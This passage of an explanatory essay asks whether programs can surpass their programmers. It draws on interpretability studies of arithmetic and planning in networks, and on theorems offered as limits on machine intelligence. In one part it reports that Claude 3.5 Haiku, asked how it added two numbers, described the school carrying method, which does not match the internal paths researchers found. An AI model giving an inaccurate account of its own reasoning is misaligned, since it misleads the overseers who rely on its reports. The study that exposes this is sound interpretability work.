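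Neel Nanda, who researches how neural networks work internally, told 80,000 Hours that the last decade's progress did not come from people carefully designing good networks. That is an insider's judgement, and someone who thinks programmers' intelligence limits that of their machines may suspect that engineers somehow wrote the skills into the architecture. Researchers in Nanda's field, mechanistic interpretability, can test this because they try to work out from a network's internal numbers how it produces its outputs. If engineers had built in the method, these researchers should find what the engineers intended.

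### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The network has about 226,000 weights, judging by the sizes of its layers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

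The network first memorized the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through that data, its accuracy on sums it hadn't been trained on rose to nearly 100%. It couldn't have memorized those answers, so the researchers examined the network's internal workings to find out how it added.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" found that a network trained to do addition modulo 113 used trigonometry. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the two angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scores every possible answer with a cosine that reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is right. On any one circle, some wrong answer scores above 0.998, so the network uses five circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. The wrong answers that nearly tie on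 one circle score lower on others, and only the right answer scores close to 1 on all five.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. It did no better than chance without the five that correspond to the circles, and slightly better than before without the other 95%.

No one had put a sine or cosine into the code, which specified only the correct sums. The mathematics is old, and the researchers recognized the method because they already knew it. They also created the conditions for it, since the late jump in accuracy didn't happen without regularization, such as a constant pull on the weights toward zero. Engineers' choices can also affect which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different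 mechanisms for the same task.

Researchers took longer to explain how networks multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a small network learned to multiply modulo a prime number by turning the problem into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, 3<sup>2</sup> equals 2 and 3<sup>3</sup> equals 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 5, and 3<sup>5</sup> equals 5, the right answer. Earlier researchers had seen no clear pattern because they analysed the weights with mathematics suited to addition. If people had designed this method into the network, they probably would not have needed years of research to recognize it.

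### How language models add and plan

These small networks were trained only on arithmetic. Language models also learn to add, although they are pretrained only to predict text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, which got between 77% and 98% of two-digit sums right. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines several circles for properties such as the last digit with a straight line for overall size. To add two numbers, a model combines their helices into the helix for the sum.

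Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account in which models add by using many rules of thumb, carried by particular neurons (the network's small computing units), rather than a single algorithm. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, also warn against reading too much into repeating patterns, which they found in every model they examined and even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. A pattern is therefore weak evidence of how a model works unless changing it changes the model's answers accordingly. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran such tests, and their case for the helix is stronger for addition than for some other arithmetic.

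Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out the exact last digit from a learned table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

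The part of the model that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active when the model read tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so to predict the year of volume 36, the model has to add 36 to 1959 and get 1995. The model can learn to do this without any engineer having realized that predicting academic references involves arithmetic.

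*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B is asked "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to make 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might be expected to move around that circle instead. When the researchers copied the internal numbers from the plain sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Just 28 neurons perform much of this calculation, for weekdays and hours as well as months. Asked for the month twenty months after October, the model often arrives at 30 internally and then names the wrong month, an error a programmer would have fixed with one line of code.

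Lindsey and colleagues found signs of planning when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to finish a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates before it produced the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In tests on 25 poems, they also inserted the representation of a word they had chosen, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found signs of planning in only about half the poems they examined.

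Later studies suggest that most other models do less of this. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models of different sizes the words "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to continue correctly with "an". Only the models with 14 billion weights or more did this consistently, and even they seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal numbers of several large models at the end of the first line, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. The others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of planning in 23 models.

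Researchers don't yet know how widespread planning is, but the author-limit argument doesn't depend on the answer. Its first premise is that a program does only what its author put into it, but nobody wrote the couplet routine that Lindsey and colleagues found. Peter Denning's stricter version, in which a machine gets only the knowledge its author can spell out, also fails. The engineers didn't spell out how to add with two parallel paths, and they didn't know the model was doing so until researchers looked.

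### How much of a large model anyone can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their methods gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They studied it through a simplified copy that doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the examples they published were their successes. The couplet and the sum are good evidence that the model uses some methods nobody designed, but they may not be typical of how the rest of it works.

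More recent reviews are also cautious. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of the small GPT-2 and explaining how the most advanced systems reason or plan. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that explanations are often incomplete and hard to extend to large models, but considers these open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

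Researchers disagree about how far to pursue complete explanations of neural networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where it could measure practical progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied that the ambitious approach was far from over.

If engineers had written these skills, they could point to the lines of code, and nobody would need this research. Anthropic, which made the model in the couplet experiment, states in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that models' strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". This is evidence that developers don't supply the strategies, but it doesn't show how good the strategies are. Llama's trouble with the months shows that some are clumsy.

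### "Grown, not crafted" and its critics

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted", which has become the best-known slogan for the contrast between training and programming. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares engineers to someone who gives a plant water, soil and sunlight without needing to know much about DNA or photosynthesis. Yudkowsky and Soares use the slogan mainly to argue that nobody understands these systems well enough to control what they will want. That claim differs from the one at issue here and needs more support.

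The training code and the code that runs the finished model are both programs, though the slogan can mislead people into thinking that a trained network is not one. *Grown, Not Crafted*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, acknowledges that AIs are code running on computers but describes them as unlike traditional handcrafted software. A defender of the author-limit argument can argue that if people wrote the training code and chose the data, then everything in the weights follows from what people supplied.

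That is true, and Lovelace could still say that the computer does only what people have ordered it to do. But the engineers ordered it to reduce the error, and an engineer can give that order without knowing how to do the task. Nanda and colleagues didn't have to know the trigonometric method to write the code that produced it. The objection shows that training is a kind of programming, but not that the programmer has the skills that result.

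Another objection concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by searching the web or editing files. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, accepts that language models grow through training. But it argues that the parts of an agent that set goals, plan and execute use traditional techniques and are "crafted, not grown".

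People write much of the software around a model. This software passes the model's requests to other programs, returns the results and controls what the model may do. Good software can make a system considerably more capable, so engineers deserve some of the credit for what agents achieve. But in a typical agent built on a language model, the model chooses the next step. If an engineer replaces a strong model with a weak one and leaves the surrounding software alone, the agent gets worse at the task. The couplet experiment also shows that some planning happens inside the weights, though on a very small scale. The review is right that an agent is partly handmade, but its strongest skills can still come from the trained model.

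The most substantial objection is that engineers try many architectures, filter the data, adjust the rewards and discard the runs that fail. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, run tests and make changes. Fu and colleagues show how much such choices matter. They trained different kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of text. In two of them, a simple test could identify a number's last digit from the network's representation of it with high accuracy. In an older design, the LSTM, the same test did no better than chance. Changing the data or the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) also changed how well the test worked.

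So engineers have a great deal of control over which skills a network acquires. But like the designer of Ashby's chess machine, they can set a standard they couldn't meet themselves. They need a way to tell whether a change has improved the network, which is often much easier than doing the task.

The knowledge and ability of a company's staff affect what a model learns when they write the sample answers it learns to copy or grade its answers by their own judgement. The objection that programmers' intelligence limits the machine's is strongest in these cases, and weakest when the model is scored against something independent of the staff, such as the next word of a text that none of them wrote or a sum that a computer can check.

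### Training can have a ceiling too

A network's architecture can still limit how capable it becomes through training. If the one-weight program is trained on the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 4), in which each output is the square of the input, gradient descent will settle at w = 1.8. The program will then output 1.8 and 3.6, which are both wrong. More training will not help, because the program can only multiply its input by w, and no single value of w makes that equivalent to squaring.

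Training data can also limit what a program learns. If whoever collected the original pairs had made the same mistake throughout, and the correct outputs were 4 and 8, the program would still learn to multiply by 3. It would reproduce the mistake, and its measured error would be close to zero. It is harder to say whether human writing limits language models in this way, because the writing comes from millions of people who make different mistakes.

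The skills that researchers have traced inside language models are also rather ordinary. Most adults can add 36 and 59, and a child can rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". These examples show that a network can acquire a method nobody gave it, but they don't show a network outperforming anyone. The fact that networks are trained rather than programmed therefore refutes the claim that engineers supply the skills, but it doesn't establish that the skills have no upper limit. Any such limit would have to come from what training uses, which includes the engineers' own skill at the task only when they write the examples or judge the answers themselves.

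## Does any theorem stop a program from exceeding its maker?

Samuel's checkers program played better than Samuel, but a defender of the author-limit argument could call it a small exception and say that some mathematical law rules out anything larger. Several writers have proposed such a law. But people are physical systems too. They grow from a modest amount of genetic information, and pupils often outdo their teachers, so any reading of a theorem that would also rule this out is wrong.

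### Two laws about information

Eric Holloway's version of the argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. If W is some fact about the world, X is the data that bear on it, and Y is whatever a program computes from X alone, then I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W). The output cannot carry more information about the fact than the data did.

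Suppose a bank picks a four-digit code at random, and a witness sees someone type the first two digits. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the full code contains 13.3 bits of information, and the witness has half of that information. A program that works only from the witness's account has at most a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the code on the first attempt, however clever it is.

A superintelligence would face this limit too, but the limit depends on the data, not on the programmer's intelligence. If the program can also watch a keypad video that its author never saw, it may learn the code even though the author doesn't know it. The inequality also applies to people. A pupil can't learn more about a battle from a lecture than the lecture contains, but she can go to the library and learn more than the lecturer knows.

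The inequality also doesn't apply to discoveries that follow by logic from what people already know. It concerns uncertainty about random outcomes, and the answer to a mathematical question isn't random. Whether Robbins's three equations define Boolean algebra has a fixed answer, which in this sense carries zero bits, even though Tarski could not find it and McCune's program EQP did. Sceptics of rapid AI progress can accept this. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) upholds the inequality, and its subtitle says that the singularity is not near without a different kind of method, but the paper adds that deeper search can "increase computational access to consequences already implicit in fixed data".

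Another law does cover things that aren't random. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there is no pattern to exploit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where f is a program, x is its input and c is a fixed constant. The bound holds because you can describe a program's output by giving the program, its input and an instruction to run it, so the shortest description can't be much longer than that.

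This result is the closest mathematics comes to the claim that nothing comes out of a program that did not go in, and it has no exceptions. But it doesn't limit what a program can achieve. For example, a programmer can give a proof-searching program some axioms and the rules for a valid step of reasoning. The program then generates every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a valid proof. When it finds one, it prints the theorem.

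Checking a proof is mechanical, so a competent programmer who knows only the rules could write a program, in perhaps a few hundred lines, that prints every theorem that follows from the axioms, given enough time. Many of these would be theorems that no mathematician has proved. The bound still holds, because the endless list of theorems has a description no longer than the program that prints it. To settle a particular conjecture, the program can stop as soon as it finds a proof or a disproof, if there is one. Its answer of "yes" or "no" is only one bit long, yet Tarski and his students could not find the right answer to one such conjecture.

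This program is useless in practice, because with 50 different symbols there are about 10<sup>170</sup> strings of length 100, and interesting proofs are longer than that. EQP and the program that tries every string are both short, and both would eventually prove the Robbins theorem. But EQP took eight days, while the other would still be running after the last stars had burned out. Kolmogorov complexity measures description length and ignores running time, which is the only difference between the two programs that a mathematician would care about, so it can't measure ability.

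### Information for someone with limited time

Finzi and colleagues think that both classical theories mislead people about AI because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know everything that follows from a set of rules as soon as it knew the rules, but anyone else has to work out the consequences, as Turing pointed out in his reply to Lovelace. The paper's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess from the rules alone, although both classical theories appear to imply that it learned almost nothing.

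Their alternative is a quantity called epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer can extract from data within a given computing time. Each program that can make predictions about the data within that time gets a score, which is its length plus the number of bits still needed to spell out the data using its predictions. The epiplexity is the length of the program with the lowest score. The remaining bits in that score represent the part of the data that looks random to the observer.

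Random digits have low epiplexity, because the best program just assigns every digit the same probability. The sequence 010101... also has low epiplexity, because a short rule predicts it perfectly. Epiplexity is high only when a long program predicts well enough to justify its length.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off, with a rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to name any of them. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict perfectly but learned little structure. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could find no pattern in the result. With rule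 54, they kept improving with more computing power and learned a lot of structure.

All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of work to run, so the structure in the third case didn't come from the length of the rule. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. The researchers think a model that lacks the computing power to apply the rule 48 times learns to track these patterns instead. When they let a model work through the intermediate rows and gave it enough computing power, it seems to have found the short rule, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly.

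In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities of each symbol following each other symbol. The researchers showed a model part of the table and then a sequence. The model learned to use the part it could see and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence. The generating program had no method for estimating missing parts of the table and didn't need one, because it had the whole table. So a learner can acquire a skill that the process generating its data lacks.

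Epiplexity is a new measure, and the researchers can only estimate it, by training networks and observing how their errors fall. They also warn that a lot of structure doesn't guarantee success at any particular task. Their work does mean that anyone who objects that "computation cannot create information" has to say which kind of information, because the statement is false for an observer with limited time. It doesn't show that a machine can become more intelligent than its makers.

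### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready popularized the "no free lunch" theorems about search and learning. These show that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so none is better than blind guessing.

A small example shows why. Three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and you open the first two and guess what is in the third. If you find two 1s, there are two possible fillings left, one with a 1 in the third box and one with a 0. The same is true whatever you find, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight possible fillings, even the rule "guess the opposite of what was in the second box". But if whoever fills the boxes always puts the same number in all three, guessing that number is always right and guessing the opposite is always wrong.

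To argue from this for an author limit, someone has to claim that a program does better than chance only because its programmer knew which problems it would face. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the standard reply that a good method exists for any particular problem a computer can solve. Nobody needs a method that works on all possible problems, because nearly all of them have no pattern, like a photograph in which every pixel is random, and the world is not like that. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) likewise says that the theorems apply "in the absence of structure" when it uses them to argue for diminishing returns from more data.

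The theorems do show that every learner needs what Guerzhoy calls an inductive bias, a tendency to expect some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, are particularly easy to train on photographs because their architecture suits the structure of natural images. An engineer chooses that architecture, so she deserves some of the credit. But she can know that nearby pixels tend to belong together without being able to find a tumour on a scan.

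The same theorems apply to people. Averaged over all possible worlds, a physicist predicts the next experiment no better than chance. Physicists do better in this world because it has regularities, which a program can also use.

### "Conservation of information" and evolution

Robert J. Marks, who called superintelligence a myth in his Salvo essay, developed a more elaborate version, called conservation of information, with William Dembski, a mathematician and leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that an intelligent cause shaped living things). Suppose a blind search succeeds with probability p and a better search with probability q. Dembski and Marks say the better search contains log<sub>2</sub>(q/p) bits of "active information", and they ask where it came from. In the bank code example, a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 10,000 and a guess using the witness's account succeeds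 1 time in 100, so the active information is 6.6 bits.

Dembski and Marks then prove that good searches are rare. Suppose blind guessing succeeds 1 time in 10,000, and a large pool of searches does no better on average. Then at most 1% of the searches can have a success rate of at least 1 in 100, since otherwise the average would be higher. In general, if guessing has a success rate of p, at most p/q of the searches can have a success rate of q or more. A search picked blindly from the pool therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being 100 times better than guessing. Dembski and Marks conclude that when a program searches well, an intelligent programmer must have supplied the active information.

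The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The theorem measures how rare good searches are if you pick one blindly. It doesn't imply that the only alternative is a programmer who already knows the answer. In the bank example, the information came from a witness, and a programmer could write "try the digits the witness reports" without knowing the digits. Samuel's program got its information about the weights from playing checkers. Bigelow's objection about randomness fails against Ashby's chess machine for the same reason.

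Evolution is the largest example. Natural selection needs only organisms that reproduce, small inherited differences between them, and an environment in which some do better than others. It has no knowledge or goals, yet over roughly four billion years it produced brains that can do mathematics. So there can't be a general law that a process never produces more intelligence than it has, even if François Chollet is right that no known intelligence has so far designed anything smarter than itself.

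Design theorists reject this example. They argue that natural selection beats blind search only if the fitness landscape (how survival depends on an organism's genes) is already suited to it, and that something intelligent must have chosen a suitable one. They likewise credit the success of computer simulations of evolution to information that programmers put into the scoring rules.

Natural selection would indeed fail in most conceivable fitness landscapes, because organisms with nearly identical genes would have unrelated chances of survival. But a human baby is born with dozens of new mutations and usually lives, whereas a random string of DNA of the same length would produce nothing alive. Physics and chemistry are regular, so slightly different genes mostly build slightly different bodies, which behave in similar ways. This doesn't explain why physics is regular, and a design theorist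 can attribute that regularity to a designer.

That still doesn't show that a program is limited by its programmers' intelligence. If a designer put useful information into the world at the beginning, it is still there, and a program that learns from the world can use it, as evolution did, even if the program's engineers don't have it. On the design theorists' own account, the limit on a learning machine would then depend on the designer of the universe, not on the intelligence of the staff at an AI company.

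Evolution disproves the principle that intelligence can come only from equal or greater intelligence, which is enough for the argument here. It is weaker evidence about what engineers can do, because it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and it has not produced anything more intelligent than people.

### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits what a set of axioms can prove. As Finzi and colleagues state it, every formal system has some number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L, even though nearly all long strings do. On typical machines, L is only a few thousand.

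The proof uses a version of the program that tries every string. It looks for a proof that some string has a complexity of more than 10,000 bits, and prints that string as soon as it finds one. If the program is 5,000 bits long and finds such a proof, it prints a string that supposedly needs a program of more than 10,000 bits. But a 5,000-bit program has just printed it. So either the axioms prove something false or the search never succeeds.

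The theorem limits what one can prove about complexity, but it doesn't stop anyone from making complex things. People sometimes summarize it as saying that you can't get more out of a set of axioms than you put in, which makes it sound like the author-limit argument. A program that records a million coin tosses almost certainly ends up with a string far more complex than itself, although it can't prove this. (The tosses count as input, so this doesn't break the earlier bound.) Likewise, a network may beat an engineer at chess every time even if she can't prove that it is the better player.

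Mathematicians who work from a fixed set of axioms are in the same position as the program. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies a related incompleteness result to language models. In response to the objection that people are finite too, it agrees that a person's mathematical reasoning has the same limit when modelled as a finite system. A limit that programs share with their programmers is no reason to think a program can't surpass its programmer.

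### Higher classes of machine

Selmer Bringsjord, who proposed the Lovelace test that Marks relies on, argued in 2012 that machines in one class can't create a machine in a higher class. The classes come from computability theory, which sorts machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, which a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't do. But no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which requires determining for every program whether it will eventually stop. If superintelligence means being in a higher class than Turing machines, Bringsjord's argument implies that ordinary computers can never produce it.

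The "if" is the weak point, because a machine could exceed people at every intellectual task by being better at problems that ordinary computers can already solve in principle. Samuel's program and Deep Blue belong to the same class, as do a cheap phone and the largest supercomputer. Kasparov's advantage over a beginner at chess doesn't come from being able to solve the halting problem. Bringsjord and his co-authors have accepted that such a superintelligence is coherent and may even be likely, but they don't regard it as fundamentally new. John von Neumann's argument that a machine can build one more complicated than itself was also about machines within one class.

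The Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann also used computability theory in 2012, but he started from a much higher estimate of what human thought can do. He models cognition as an endless series of finite machines, each of which takes over some of the memory of the one before, as generations of people do. The series need not be one that a program could generate, so as a whole it may solve problems that no Turing machine can. Wiedermann suggests that human-level intelligence lies at or below the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a ranking of unsolvable problems. One problem at that level is deciding whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. He argues that faster computers will not get us past this level, because the difficulty of such problems grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

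But an upper bound on human intelligence doesn't show that people ever reach it. For example, a program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture since 1742. In Wiedermann's account, any single finite mind is equivalent to a finite machine, and only the infinite series has the extra power. The series may also include people working with devices, so he does not reserve that power for biology. His hierarchy has levels above the human one and no top, and it doesn't show that a program can do no more than its author.

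### Can mathematics model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches the general intelligence of people, is impossible. In their latest version of the argument, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they reason that computers run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can model complex systems such as human beings and their surroundings only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence.

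The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble taken from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the average is about $13,000 and the typical player has about 50 cents.

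They say that machine learning has a similar problem. Its guarantees assume that a model will face cases from the same distribution as its training data. Human life keeps producing new situations, so low error in training doesn't guarantee low error later.

This is a sound warning to anyone who relies on a trained model after conditions have changed, but the lack of a guarantee does not prove that the model will fail. Even in the gamble, a player who stakes only a quarter of her money each round will typically gain about 0.6% a round, and a short program can calculate that this is the best stake. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems. If so, they still need a separate proof that no program can cope with the real ones.

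Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weakest when applied to people. They are strict materialists, so they think the brain is a physical system like any other. They also say that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. So at least one physical system can cope with a world that keeps changing. The brain had no guarantee of success either, because evolution and childhood gave it experience only of the past. Non-ergodicity therefore can't be what stops a computer, unless brains have some advantage that computers must lack.

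Landgrebe and Smith suggest that nobody can obtain a model of the brain. They accept that a computer could calculate the behaviour of a complex system if someone knew its equations and its starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the environment it constantly exchanges energy and information with. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. But evolution produced brains without a model of one, and IBM's engineers built a machine that beat Kasparov without modelling his brain. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of a brain would not predict an open environment, but the original brain can't either, and they still call it intelligent.

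William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also teaches, reviewed the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He concludes that they show the task to be impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, but don't show it to be logically impossible. The new paper doesn't show this either. In it, Landgrebe and Smith write that they "remain confident" that learning systems could not stay reliable as conditions keep changing.

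Landgrebe and Smith also spend several pages on flaws in the tests that companies use to show progress. They cite an OpenAI audit that found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 programming problems it examined, but they acknowledge that bad tests can't prove that machines lack ability. Their most testable claim is that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Read literally, this is false, because the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned to add correctly on nearly all the sums it had never seen. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they meant new kinds of situations, and that those sums were of the same kind as the ones in training. That version is more plausible, but it is a prediction about how far learning will carry over, and no theorem settles it.

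### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) is the most rigorous attempt at an impossibility proof. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, so some program for human-level AI exists in principle. It claims that finding such a program by machine learning is intractable, because the time and data needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the AI must handle that no realistic amount would be enough.

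They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. She only needs a non-negligible chance of finding one.

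The proof shows that if Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, it would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that has no fast solution. In this problem, you receive examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, and you are promised that either some small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

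We can now give the examples to Dr. Ingenia's method as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the program it produces on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, we are in the first case, and if the method keeps failing after several attempts, we are almost certainly in the second. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist either, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

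Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the gap. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, but the proof allows data of any kind that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail at Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction. The proof therefore covers only methods that can learn from *any* such data, and computer scientists already knew that no fast method can do that. Some data, such as the output of a good cipher, are easy to produce but practically impossible to learn from.

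Guerzhoy shows how much the proof would rule out by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. No step of the proof changes, so it would imply that learning to label ImageNet is intractable too, but neural networks have learned to do it. By the same proof, it would even be intractable to learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

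A defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour includes some unlearnable data, because people can carry out ciphers with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the examples include the working on paper. If they leave out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody could predict the result, so a failure to predict it would show little about intelligence. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. It might still be intractable, but someone would have to show this from the structure of human behaviour itself.

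Children give reason for doubt, because they learn to behave like people within a few years, from far fewer examples than Dr. Ingenia could collect. Evolution has given their brains a suitable inductive bias for this, and evolution had limited time as well. Its four billion years are very short compared with the times that intractability involves. A search through 2<sup>300</sup> possibilities would have more cases to check than there are atoms in the observable universe.

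The general problem of acting well is hard for people too. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* notes that choosing a rational action in every possible situation has special cases that are computationally intractable. People still manage most of the situations they meet, so a finite brain can handle the cases that matter to it even when the general problem is intractable.

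Even a repaired proof would apply only to programs that learn to imitate people. A superintelligence wouldn't have to behave like a person, any more than Deep Blue had to choose its moves as Kasparov did. Also, Dr. Ingenia, the engineer in the proof, may use any learning method, so the theorem would limit a genius as much as a mediocre programmer.

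## Can a network trained on human work surpass the people who produced it?

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues applied only to programs that learn to imitate people, but language models start out this way, since in pretraining they learn to continue text that people wrote. Someone who gives up the claim that engineers limit a program can therefore argue that the writers of its training text do. In this data-limit version of the argument, a network learns to produce text like its training data, so it can at best match the best of those writers.

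This version fits the way companies build language models, and it doesn't assume that engineers put in skills they lack. But it still allows a model to match the best writer on every subject, from law to chemistry, which no individual does.

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) thinks that imitation can easily produce a model that makes smaller errors than the average person, or even than the best single person across all questions taken together. It is much harder to beat whoever is best at each question, and a superintelligence would have to do that on almost every question.

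### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Pretraining scores a network on predicting each token before seeing it, which can be far harder than producing the token. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a list in which each line has the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer of a line can pick two primes, say 101 and 113, and multiply them, but the network sees 11,413 and has to work out which primes made it. If the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

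A scientist writing up an experiment only has to report what happened, whereas a network trained to predict the text has to anticipate the result. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Brahe never found the laws that govern their motion. But a network that had to predict his next entry for Mars would score better if it had found those laws, so training would favour any change to its weights that brought it closer to finding them.

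The score therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human level. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post accepted this but objected to his stronger claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human". One pointed out that intelligence beyond the human level would help with being human too, since cleverer people are better at most of what people try to do. Rewarding better predictions also doesn't guarantee that a particular network will make them. The page about Brahe acknowledges that models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

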